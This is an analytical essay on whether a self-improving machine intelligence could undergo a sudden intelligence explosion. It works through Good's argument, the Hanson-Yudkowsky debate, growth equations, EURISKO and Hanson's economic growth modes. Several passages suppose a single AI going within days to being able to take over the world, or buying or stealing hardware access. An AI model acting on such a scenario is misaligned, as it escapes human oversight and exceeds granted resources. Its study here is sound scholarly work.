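# Whether a self-improving machine intelligence could undergo a discontinuous intelligence explosion

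## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would make it discontinuous?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the machines end up far beyond human ability. The British statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. Most of the argument since then has been about its pace. Some people expect machine intelligence to transform the world roughly as earlier technologies did, across many firms and countries at once. Others think a single system could go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks.

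The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term. According to Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think, and Good described the mechanism in 1959.

### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) packs the case into a single paragraph. Taken apart, it runs like this:

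1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

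The definition and the remark about design are hard to dispute, but the conclusion about "even better machines" needs one more step. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

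Good called it unquestionable that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but this is the most disputed step in his argument. An endless sequence of better machines need not produce an explosion, because the gains may shrink. Suppose that on some scale the first machine scores 100, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the previous one. Every machine improves on its designer, but none reaches 120. For later machines to be far more intelligent than the first, the gains must stay the same size, or at least not shrink too quickly. This would follow from what Chalmers later named the "proportionality thesis", the assumption that, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion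 Microeconomics*, rightly treats this as the open problem, since Good's premises don't establish it.

The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that self-improvement may not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that better software cannot replace, such as computing power or data.

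Good's argument also doesn't include a timetable. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but the argument doesn't depend on that forecast. Chalmers's own version goes from human-level AI to AI above the human level, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows decades for each of these two steps, so someone could accept his whole argument without expecting a sudden event.

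A related idea, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, does include a timetable. He credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), with a compact version by Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996). Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the speedup before it became infinite, though Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near those limits. Faster thinking is logically distinct from better thinking, so either explosion could happen without the other.

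### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, turned Good's paragraph into a dispute that continues today. They first exchanged posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* on 23 June 2008, then wrote about the subject almost daily from 12 November to mid-December. On 29 June 2011 they debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the posts and a transcript of the live debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their slang for a very fast takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

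Yudkowsky's June post begins with the *optimisation process*, which is anything that can hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never make something that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars must optimise a great deal. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimisation processes, though neither is perfect. Yudkowsky then separates the *object level*, the things a process improves, from the *meta-level*, the process that improves them. He argues that in Earth's history so far, the things these processes produced have had almost no ability to change the processes themselves, and his case depends on what happens when that changes.

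In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. In Yudkowsky's example, users ask an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming task, except that the AI's own memory runs on such an algorithm. The AI can install the new algorithm and use its better memory on the next task, which may be to improve another part of its own design. Cunningham and colleagues complain that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every tool humans have ever made. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

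Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to forecast an intelligence explosion. An *outside view* predicts that a new case will turn out like similar past ones, while an *inside view* reasons from the causes at work in the case itself. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works better where the past cases share their causes and planners tend to be optimistic, and that an inside view can be exact where engineers understand every part, as with the first moon rocket. For something without precedent he trusted neither, and used a "weak" inside view, which reasons about causes but draws only loose, qualitative conclusions. On that basis he was willing to say that progress ought to speed up, but not that its doubling time would halve.

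Hanson preferred concepts that economists had tested for decades on the growth of whole economies over ones that Yudkowsky had worked out alone. Yudkowsky answered that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one comparison class already assumes most of the conclusion. That complaint is fair, but treating self-improving AI as unlike anything before it also assumes a good deal.

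### Three shapes of growth

A small equation makes the talk of explosions more exact. Let A be the ability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that ability feeds back into its own improvement:

dA/dt = kA^(1+p)

Here k sets the overall speed, and p sets how strongly current ability helps or hinders further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^p, so the sign of p determines the shape of the curve.

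- If p is below 0, the growth rate falls as ability rises. Ability still climbs, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If p is exactly 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If p is above 0, the growth rate rises with ability, and the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Starting from A₀, the curve goes to infinity at t = 1/(kpA₀^p). This is a *finite-time singularity*.

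Cunningham and colleagues classify growth in the same way but use a different measure. They measure the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when ability rises by 1%, with human labour and computing hardware held fixed. This number is 1+p in the equation above, so their threshold of one corresponds to p = 0. They call growth above this threshold *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress whose growth rate keeps rising even though nobody adds people or machines.

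In 2008 Yudkowsky illustrated feedback with a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount each year, so the total collected grows linearly (p = −1 in the equation). An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets compound growth (p = 0). Yudkowsky added that he did not think anyone could get a description of a self-improving AI by solving equations like this. His caution also applies to the equation here, which classifies the possible kinds of growth but can't establish which one is real.

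For example, if A₀ = 1, k = 0.5 a year and p = 0.5, the singularity falls at 1/(0.5 × 0.5 × 1) = 4 years. Until then, ability follows A = 1/(1 − t/4)².

| Years elapsed | Ability | Growth rate at that moment, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 200% |
| 3.5 | 64 | 400% |
| 3.75 | 256 | 800% |

The first quadrupling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months. These intervals are the same as in the speed explosion, and as they keep halving, their sum approaches the same limit of four years.

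It is tempting to call such a curve discontinuous, and that is a mistake. At every moment before the end of year four, the curve has a definite slope, and the slope itself changes gradually. A forecaster with good data from the first two years and the right equation could have drawn the rest. A *discontinuity* is a jump well above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that it delivers at once. If ability had stood at 4 at the end of year two and at 16 the next morning, that would be a discontinuity: about 1.4 years of progress, at the rate then current, in one night. On the actual curve the same gain takes a year. (A forecaster who assumed steady exponential growth and checked once a year would still get a shock in year three, so what looks like a jump depends partly on the trend one had in mind.)

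No real quantity goes to infinity, so p has to fall at some point, and Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect acceleration to come in spurts. A rising growth rate also doesn't always lead to a singularity. If the growth rate rises only in proportion to the logarithm of ability, growth accelerates forever but ability remains finite at every date. Some of the confusion comes from two uses of the term "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for ability that reaches infinity in finite time. Good's definition, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also use in their dispute, requires only that machines far surpass human intelligence.

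### Four claims that people run together

Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion may mean that AI speeds up progress, that the speedup sustains itself, that it arrives as a jump, or that it happens inside one machine. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others, although each can be true without the next one being true.

**A speedup need not sustain itself.** Better tools make researchers faster, but if the extra research doesn't improve the tools enough, the growth rate stops rising unless people keep adding labour or hardware. Cunningham and colleagues think AI was in about this position in September 2026. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models. Their rough estimate is that each extra point has to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself, and that the gain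 has been around 9% per point since coding agents arrived. They also report that the gain per point has been increasing.

**Self-sustaining acceleration need not involve a jump**, as the curve in the table proves. The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky describes, shows that a process can also become self-sustaining without a jump. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi had a control rod drawn out of a pile of uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 further neutrons. The reaction then sustained itself, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until Fermi's team shut the pile down. The count grew exponentially at a constant rate, and the instruments showed no jump when the reaction crossed the threshold.

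Yudkowsky draws a less comforting lesson from the same pile, which is that smooth growth can be far too fast to react to. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released with a delay, and the reaction depended on them. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The curve would have been just as smooth, but nobody would have had time to insert the control rod. Showing that an intelligence explosion would be continuous therefore does not show that there would be time to respond to it.

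A jump can happen across many machines at once. If someone discovered an insight that made any AI system ten times better at research, and published it, every laboratory would jump in the same month. Hanson's favourite precedents are somewhat similar. In the 2011 debate, he described the industrial revolution as an abrupt change in the growth rate of the world economy, and observed that Edinburgh, an early home of the new technology, gained some advantage but did not take over the world.

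A later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. A jump can happen without any feedback, for instance when an AI system gains access to a large stock of existing computing power. The gain is sudden, but it ends once the system is using all of it. One project could also come to dominate without a jump. In November 2008, Yudkowsky allowed that if nobody shares technology, a leader's advantage may compound until the others no longer matter.

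His own prediction combined all four. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, although he later wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. He noted that most critics objected to "fast". Hanson objected to "local", and the motion for their live debate was accordingly about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson was prepared for an enormous speedup, but he doubted that a single AI, programmed by hand rather than copied from a human brain, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In November 2008 he put the chance of that below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

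## Why might a machine that can rewrite its whole design speed up suddenly?

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff rests largely on how he read the history of life. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, his June 2008 post, he argues that a machine able to redesign its own thinking would end the old separation between object level and meta-level, and he expected the old growth curves to end with it. (The 2013 volume reprints the post as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*.)

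### The protected meta-level

A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the process that produced it, which was mutation, recombination and reproduction over a very long time. Each adaptation can open the way to others, but none of them changes that process. Yudkowsky therefore describes natural selection as a protected interpreter, because the genes it works on cannot rewrite it. In programming, an interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions in another program.

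He makes exceptions for cells, DNA and sex. Sex added mating and the shuffling of genes between two parents to the old cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, and so changed how selection itself works. He thinks a good programmer would come up with these ideas in the first ten minutes, yet biologists divide the history of life into epochs around them. He takes this as a sign of how much even a crude improvement to the meta-level can do.

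Improvements to the process of evolution itself are rare despite their large effects. Yudkowsky gives a good reason in *Life's Story Continues*, one of the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two. An engineer who wanted a faster process could aim for one directly, so the rarity of these improvements in evolution is poor evidence that they are hard to make.

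Most animals can learn, but what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its skills are narrow. A beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Humans can design almost anything, and language and writing let each generation start from what the last one knew. Human design is also much faster than evolution. By Yudkowsky's 2013 figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

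But the brain then became the new protected level. Science has taught people to think better without changing the brain itself. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, did not make its discoverer able to apply it perfectly. The advice to test ideas by experiment is valuable to a human but useless to a chimpanzee, so its value must depend mostly on the brain that receives it.

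Brains do rewire themselves, as one reader of the 2008 post objected. In blind people, the visual cortex takes over the reading of Braille, and taxi drivers develop a larger hippocampus, a region involved in remembering places. But a taxi driver's brain changes its connections by a learning rule that the driver can neither inspect nor replace, so the protected level is the learning rule rather than the connections.

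Hanson's objection is harder to answer. In a comment on Yudkowsky's November 2008 post *Recursion, Magic*, he pointed out that many important innovations let people deliberately improve something they had previously had to take as given, and that each thing they learn to improve helps them improve the others. He asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Yudkowsky's answer amounts to a bet that the brain's hidden algorithms matter far more than anything people have built on top of them. Comparing humans with chimpanzees lends that bet some support, but nobody can tell from the comparison how much better than a human brain a design could get.

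A machine that can rewrite its whole design has no protected level of this kind. The processor's instruction set stays fixed at first, and the laws of physics stay fixed permanently, but neither is part of the process that designs improvements. The machine can improve everything that shapes its search for improvements. This description is sound, since nothing in Earth's history has worked that way. Yudkowsky relies on a picture to address the separate question of how fast such a machine would improve.

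### Folding the graph in on itself

Hanson tried to state the argument precisely in *AI Go Foom*, another post of November 2008. As he summarised it, a machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign all of its hardware, while people in practice change themselves mainly by thinking new thoughts. A mind with no arbitrary limit on its capacity can keep improving, and it improves faster as it gets smarter and can change more of its parts, so it must grow faster than a human brain. On this argument, the faster-growing mind eventually overtakes the slower one however far behind it starts, and with a large enough advantage a single computer could go within days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

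The speedup is sudden in this version of the argument only because the difference in growth rates is assumed to be "large enough". Something that grows at 4% a year will overtake something a thousand times its size that grows at 3%, but only after about 700 years.

Yudkowsky replied by proposing to split the speed of an optimisation process into the resources it uses, how efficiently it turns them into search, and how many better designs lie close to the current one. He would then fit curves to the history of life and technology, and apply the same curves to an AI that puts much of its output into raising its own efficiency. He expected the resulting curve to stay flat below some threshold and go "FOOM" above it.

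His illustration is a labourer with a wheelbarrow. If the labourer pushes at a constant speed, a graph of position against time is a straight line. Now let the speed be proportional to the distance x that the wheelbarrow has already covered:

dx/dt = cx

The solution is x = x₀e^(ct), an exponential curve. Distance was only the output of the process before, but now it also determines the speed. This is what Yudkowsky means by folding the graph in on itself.

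An exponential curve, the p = 0 case that the reinvested bond follows in the previous section, is hardly an explosion. But the result of folding a graph depends on its original shape. In 2013 Yudkowsky folded Moore's Law, taken loosely as an exponential rise in computing speed, which gives the speed explosion in continuous form. Let computer speed be e^s, where s is the thinking time that researchers have put in. Once the researchers run on the computers, ds/dt = e^s. Starting from s = 0 at t = 0, speed is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1.

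The same operation has very little effect on a process with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose that ability is ln(1 + s), where s is now the total effort so far. After 1,000 units of time, ability reaches 6.9 if effort is constant, and only 9.1 if the improver adds all its growing ability to the effort.

| Progress while the improver stays fixed | Progress after folding |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic: each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the effort before it | Still close to logarithmic |
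| Linear | Exponential |
| Exponential | Infinite in finite time |

A crude calculation shows why self-improvement could have a threshold. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, a single initial improvement leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, including the first, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky concluded that a process good at developing other processes will either stall or explode when applied to itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace.

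He later named the quantity behind k "returns on cognitive reinvestment". It measures how much extra ability a mind gets by spending its present ability on larger, faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes:

- With k below 1 there is an *intelligence fizzle*. Engineers could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries would be gone, and millions of copies would get only a little further than one.
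- With k slightly above 1 there is *intelligence combustion*, a view that he attributes roughly to Hanson. AIs take over a growing share of the world's mental work, and economic growth gradually picks up.
- With k far above 1, and quick reinvestment, there is an explosion. The AI can rewrite its software, or buy or steal access to more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

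World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, which counts against the claim that only flat and explosive curves are likely. It grew as if k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, had stayed a little above 1, even though the economy was full of intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries. If a whole civilisation can stay in that narrow range for so long, something may be holding it there, such as problems that get harder about as fast as researchers get more numerous and better equipped. Yudkowsky would answer that human brains stayed constant all that time, and that an AI's design need not. That is a good reason to expect k to change, but it doesn't show that k would skip the range that produces steady growth. The assumption that it would seems to be the weakest step in his argument.

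The size of the effect should also depend on how much of the meta-level becomes open to change. In the June post, Yudkowsky imagined drugs that each add five IQ points, and he found it plausible that these would cut the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to something like seven. But he couldn't accept a forecast from past growth that gave a doubling time of one month whether the next great innovation was a set of pills or a machine that rewrites itself. Hanson (2008) replied in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that he had made his forecast without assuming which innovation would come next. He did not claim that all innovations would have the same effect.

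### Two programs that rewrote themselves

Yudkowsky's own examples in *Recursion, Magic* show how little an AI may gain from access to its own code. The simpler one is an optimising compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Programmers can write a compiler in the language it compiles and then run it on itself. The new compiler is faster, but it applies the same optimisations as the old one, so a second round produces the same code again.

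Yudkowsky himself points out an exception. Some compilers might run out of time before they have tried every optimization they know, and a faster version would try more of them. Suppose that the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, and that improvement is proportional to the work done. The next version will be 24% faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8%. Each gain leads to another a fifth as large, so k is 0.2 and the speed levels off at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the original.

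The more interesting example is EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which were for improving heuristics, including themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write the rules so that they could modify one another without constantly breaking. He applied EURISKO to circuit design and to a war game called Traveller, where it became champion without having played a human before. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

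In one respect EURISKO was more recursive than either evolution or humanity, because it could change the rules by which it changed its rules. It still stopped making progress. Lenat helped by pruning its heuristics, but eventually he couldn't improve it any further either. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight. EURISKO made its changes blindly or by simple rules, which is a slow way to search for better designs.

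Hanson noted that Lenat had his own explanation, which had led him to start Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer piece by piece. Hanson found it quite plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it. The disagreement matters for the speed of a takeoff. If EURISKO lacked some general method of insight, progress might restart abruptly once someone finds that method. If it instead lacked a vast stock of knowledge, its successors would have to build up that stock, so there is less reason to expect a sudden change.

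EURISKO is also weaker evidence than either of them suggests. According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, nobody was known to have confirmed Lenat's results or even seriously tried to. The post raises the possibility of a "Clever Hans" effect, named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people around it. EURISKO certainly failed to take off, but it is unclear how much of its earlier success came from its changes to itself and how much from Lenat.

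### What if each gain costs exponentially more?

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky explains an objection he had heard from many people, that each equal step of self-improvement might need exponentially more rewriting. For most interesting problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance takes an exponential increase in computing power, because the number of possibilities to search grows so quickly. If self-improvement follows the same pattern, an AI that spends an amount of work w on itself would get a return of log(w). Reinvesting that return would give log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, the first return is 10. Reinvestment raises it to about 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing.

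One reader of the June post raised the related problem that some tasks have a best possible algorithm. Replacing a simple sorting method, which takes about n² steps for n items, with a good one that takes about n log n cuts the work for a million items by a factor of around 50,000. No later improvement can be that large, because any method must at least look at every item.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of human evolution. He argued that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on the hominids, the line that led to humans. If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much work as the one before, it would have taken ten times as long. But he noted that going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

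Checking what the objection implies is a legitimate way to argue, but this check is rough. Yudkowsky himself calls this version "incredibly oversimplified", and he raises the worry that *Homo erectus* is a convenient milestone only because it lived long enough ago to have its own species name. Nobody has a scale on which the two steps are equal. Selection pressure may not have been constant either. If cleverness became more advantageous as hominid societies grew more complicated, evolution could have kept up its pace even as the steps got much harder. The evidence also has a selection effect, since only a species that had reached human intelligence could ask how hard it was to reach.

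Even if the reply is right, it applies only to intelligence up to the human level and to search by mutation. A self-improving AI would start near that level and search differently. So hominid evolution is decent evidence against the view that intelligence always brings logarithmic returns, but it can't establish that k is above 1 for an AI.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report lists many other growth records, which show different patterns. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating. But with better algorithms, the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. Intel's research spending has grown exponentially, and its chips have improved exponentially at a faster rate. Yudkowsky also admits to sharing a cynical view that in many sciences, exponentially more investment produces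 about the same amount of progress each year.

He argued that all these records are true at once, so a good theory has to explain every one of them. He wanted people to model the underlying causes instead of extending whichever curve they preferred. He drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 examined the Phillips curve, a measured trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The curve looked stable while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank tried to exploit the trade-off, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted.

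Moore's Law may have the same weakness. People measured it while human engineers designed the chips, and its doubling time presumably depends on how fast those engineers think. If they thought a million times faster, they would get through a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and it would be strange if the next generation of chips still took them eighteen months. Yudkowsky allows that building and testing the chips could still slow them down. In its most defensible form, the protected meta-level argument is that a trend measured with the improver held fixed may not continue when the improver changes. Yudkowsky concedes that this gives only the direction of the change, upwards, and not its size.

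### Hanson's test against history

Hanson answered the June post on the day it appeared, by treating it as a theory of history and testing it. He called the theory "meta-level determinism" and found in it a ranking of innovations by their effect on growth:

1. A new dominant process of optimisation has the largest effect. Natural selection was one, human brains with culture were another, and an AI with full access to its own design would be the next.
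2. Improvements to the meta-level of an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, have a smaller effect.
3. Object-level innovations that open the way to others have the smallest.

If that is right, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and of human culture. Hanson compared this prediction with a list of the main dramatic events in the fossil record. Yudkowsky went through the same events five months later in *Life's Story Continues*.

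| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Mostly opened new designs to the search; whether it changed the meta-level is a matter of taste |
| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 | No significance |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | No significance |
| Sexual reproduction (date uncertain) | 1.1 | The classic meta-level change |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 | Opened a huge range of designs, but left evolution working as before |

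Hanson thought that perhaps two of the five belonged on his second level and none on the first. Yudkowsky's count is about the same. Hanson added that the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable than these events, though he granted that the fossil record is too poor for a strict test. One of his readers disagreed, pointing out that North America's large animals disappeared around the time people arrived.

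Hanson put more weight on recent history, where the data are better. By his figures, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas the ranking implies that the first should stand out. He also thought the theory was wrong about the causes. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Farming more plausibly began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without achieving much, and Hanson guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

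Yudkowsky felt over-interpreted, and said he hadn't thought of farming when he was considering major innovations. He reasoned that farming mattered because it supported a hundred times as many people, all doing some optimising, and because its surpluses led to taxes, cities, specialists and eventually writing. He therefore agreed with Hanson that farming came first. But if growing more food can affect the meta-level by increasing the number of brains, the line between the two levels is less sharp than the argument in the June post requires.

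Yudkowsky answered more fully in *Observing Optimization*, in November. Hanson had measured population and output, and Yudkowsky replied that these are poor measures of how well a process searches for designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that used 10% more energy and was 20% better at hunting would replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits were fixed, the same food would support about 9% fewer wolves, so the population would shrink even though the design had improved. To see how sex affected evolution, he would look at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones when conditions change, or at how much genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations. He expected both to have increased. But it is hard to predict from this what fossils would show, and he couldn't even say whether sex should have led to more species or fewer.

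Hanson found this unsatisfying. He asked why we should worry that a future change to the meta-level will cause an acceleration if past changes did not coincide with past accelerations. He also hoped that Yudkowsky had other data to support his concepts if he couldn't connect them to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that the concepts must fit the data closely to predict a doubling time, but much less closely to judge whether the curves fall into the narrow range that permits a smooth takeoff.

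Hanson has the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. The claim in the June post that after each change to the meta-level "everything proceeds faster from there" is about the historical record, and estimating the width of the narrow range also requires data. But his test is more limited than it appears, because nothing in the fossil record repeatedly redesigned its own designer. Sex changed how evolution works, and evolution then continued in the new way without another round of redesign. Yudkowsky's restated thesis was that if history looks like this without recursion, people should imagine what recursion would add. A history of isolated changes can't refute or support that thesis.

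By the end of the exchange, Hanson was willing to say that changes to the meta-level may well be bigger on average than other innovations, as long as Yudkowsky agreed that other things matter too, such as how many new designs an innovation brings within reach. Yudkowsky had just written something close to this.

Hanson also makes an objection that doesn't rely on fossil evidence. A system that can change its own meta-level may lack the wisdom to change it usefully, so gaining that ability might not be a dramatic event. EURISKO fits this objection well. Yudkowsky agreed about weak systems, which he had compared to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. They still disagree about how long an AI would have enough wisdom to make some useful changes to itself but too little to set off a cascade.

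### Engelbart's tools

Hanson also had an example of people who deliberately tried to improve the improvers. He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep the best versions to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools like this. Engelbart didn't want to take over the world, but he assembled a skilled team to carry out the plan. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing.

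Engelbart understood early what the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, could do, and he was right about many of the details. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team broke up. The team's tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do any better.

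Yudkowsky replied that a mouse isn't recursive enough. Engelbart could make it easier to cut and paste text, but he couldn't change the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences and arguments. If he overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. The team also depended on the rest of the world for most of its progress. If it produced only 1% of the advances it used, even a 50% gain in its own productivity would speed up its overall progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky suggested that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

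Hanson was incredulous at the suggestion that computers had made office workers only 10% more productive, and asked whether that figure was meant to apply even to making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about *reinvestable* improvement, the part of the gain that goes into tools for making still better tools. A worker may get much more done with a computer without getting much better at inventing better computers.

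Yudkowsky made up these percentages to illustrate his point, and he found his explanation after the fact. But it implies that the loop stays weak as long as human thought does most of the research, and becomes powerful only when machines do the thinking too. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose machines do part of the research a thousand times faster than people, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the machines do 90% of the work, research goes about ten times as fast. At 99% it goes about 90 times as fast, and at 100% a thousand times. Handing over the last 1% of the work adds far more speed than handing over the first 99%. Engelbart's tools took over only a small part of the work, so their failure is weak evidence about a machine that takes over all of it. Whether the final step would feel sudden depends on how long the last few per cent take to automate.

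## What does the record of economic growth predict?

Hanson rejected the idea of one machine taking over within days, but he still expected much faster economic growth. In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008) he forecast that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, would at some point switch to doubling every week to every month. The switch would take a few years at most. He based this forecast on how often growth had sped up before and by how much, not on any theory of intelligence.

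### Growth modes

In Hanson's work, a *growth mode* is an era in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. Hanson (1998, revised 2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such modes to 54 estimates of world output from two million years BC to the present. The economic historian Bradford DeLong had derived most of the estimates from population figures. Population is a fairly good proxy for output before recent centuries, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and output rose mainly because there were more people.

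By Hanson's figures, there were about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and 4 million humans when farming began. That 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, so the forager population doubled about every 230,000 years. Hanson rounds this to 250,000 years in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for a wider audience. The table uses his rounded figures and takes the row on brains from the earlier paper.

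| Era | Doubling time | Speedup over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size of the largest) | 34 million years | – | 16 |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | about 140 times | 9 |
| Farmers | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may need an economy of some minimum size or density. Once it is possible, it starts as a tiny sector that grows at its own pace inside the old economy. It barely affects the totals until it is large, so the change could come with little warning. A sector that is a millionth of the world economy needs 20 doublings to match the rest, which takes 20 months if it doubles monthly and 20 weeks if it doubles weekly.

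In the equation dA/dt = kA^(1+p), where A now stands for world output, p stays at 0 within each era and k jumps at each transition. So Hanson forecast an enormous speedup without self-sustaining acceleration, because growth settles at the new rate.

### Which baseline gives "a week to a month"?

The forecast does not follow from the figures printed beside it. Dividing fifteen years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. The difference matters because an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold.

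Hanson gives no other baseline in the article, but his earlier paper contains one that fits. He had tried two ways of joining the modes together. One simply adds exponential curves, and it needs four of them, including an awkward one with a 58-year doubling time between farming and industry. Its industrial curve doubles every 15 years. The other method, which he preferred, needs only three curves and combines an old mode x with a new mode y like this:

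total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger and the switch is abrupt, while a value close to 0 makes the switch very slow. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the start of farming and a = 0.094 for the start of industry. In this fit, the industrial transition is so slow that the new mode would not match the old one until 2020, and the new mode's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives about 5.5 weeks and 1.3 weeks, close to "a month" and "a week". The blog post *Phase Shifts* also starts from a doubling time of about six years and arrives at a doubling every week or two.

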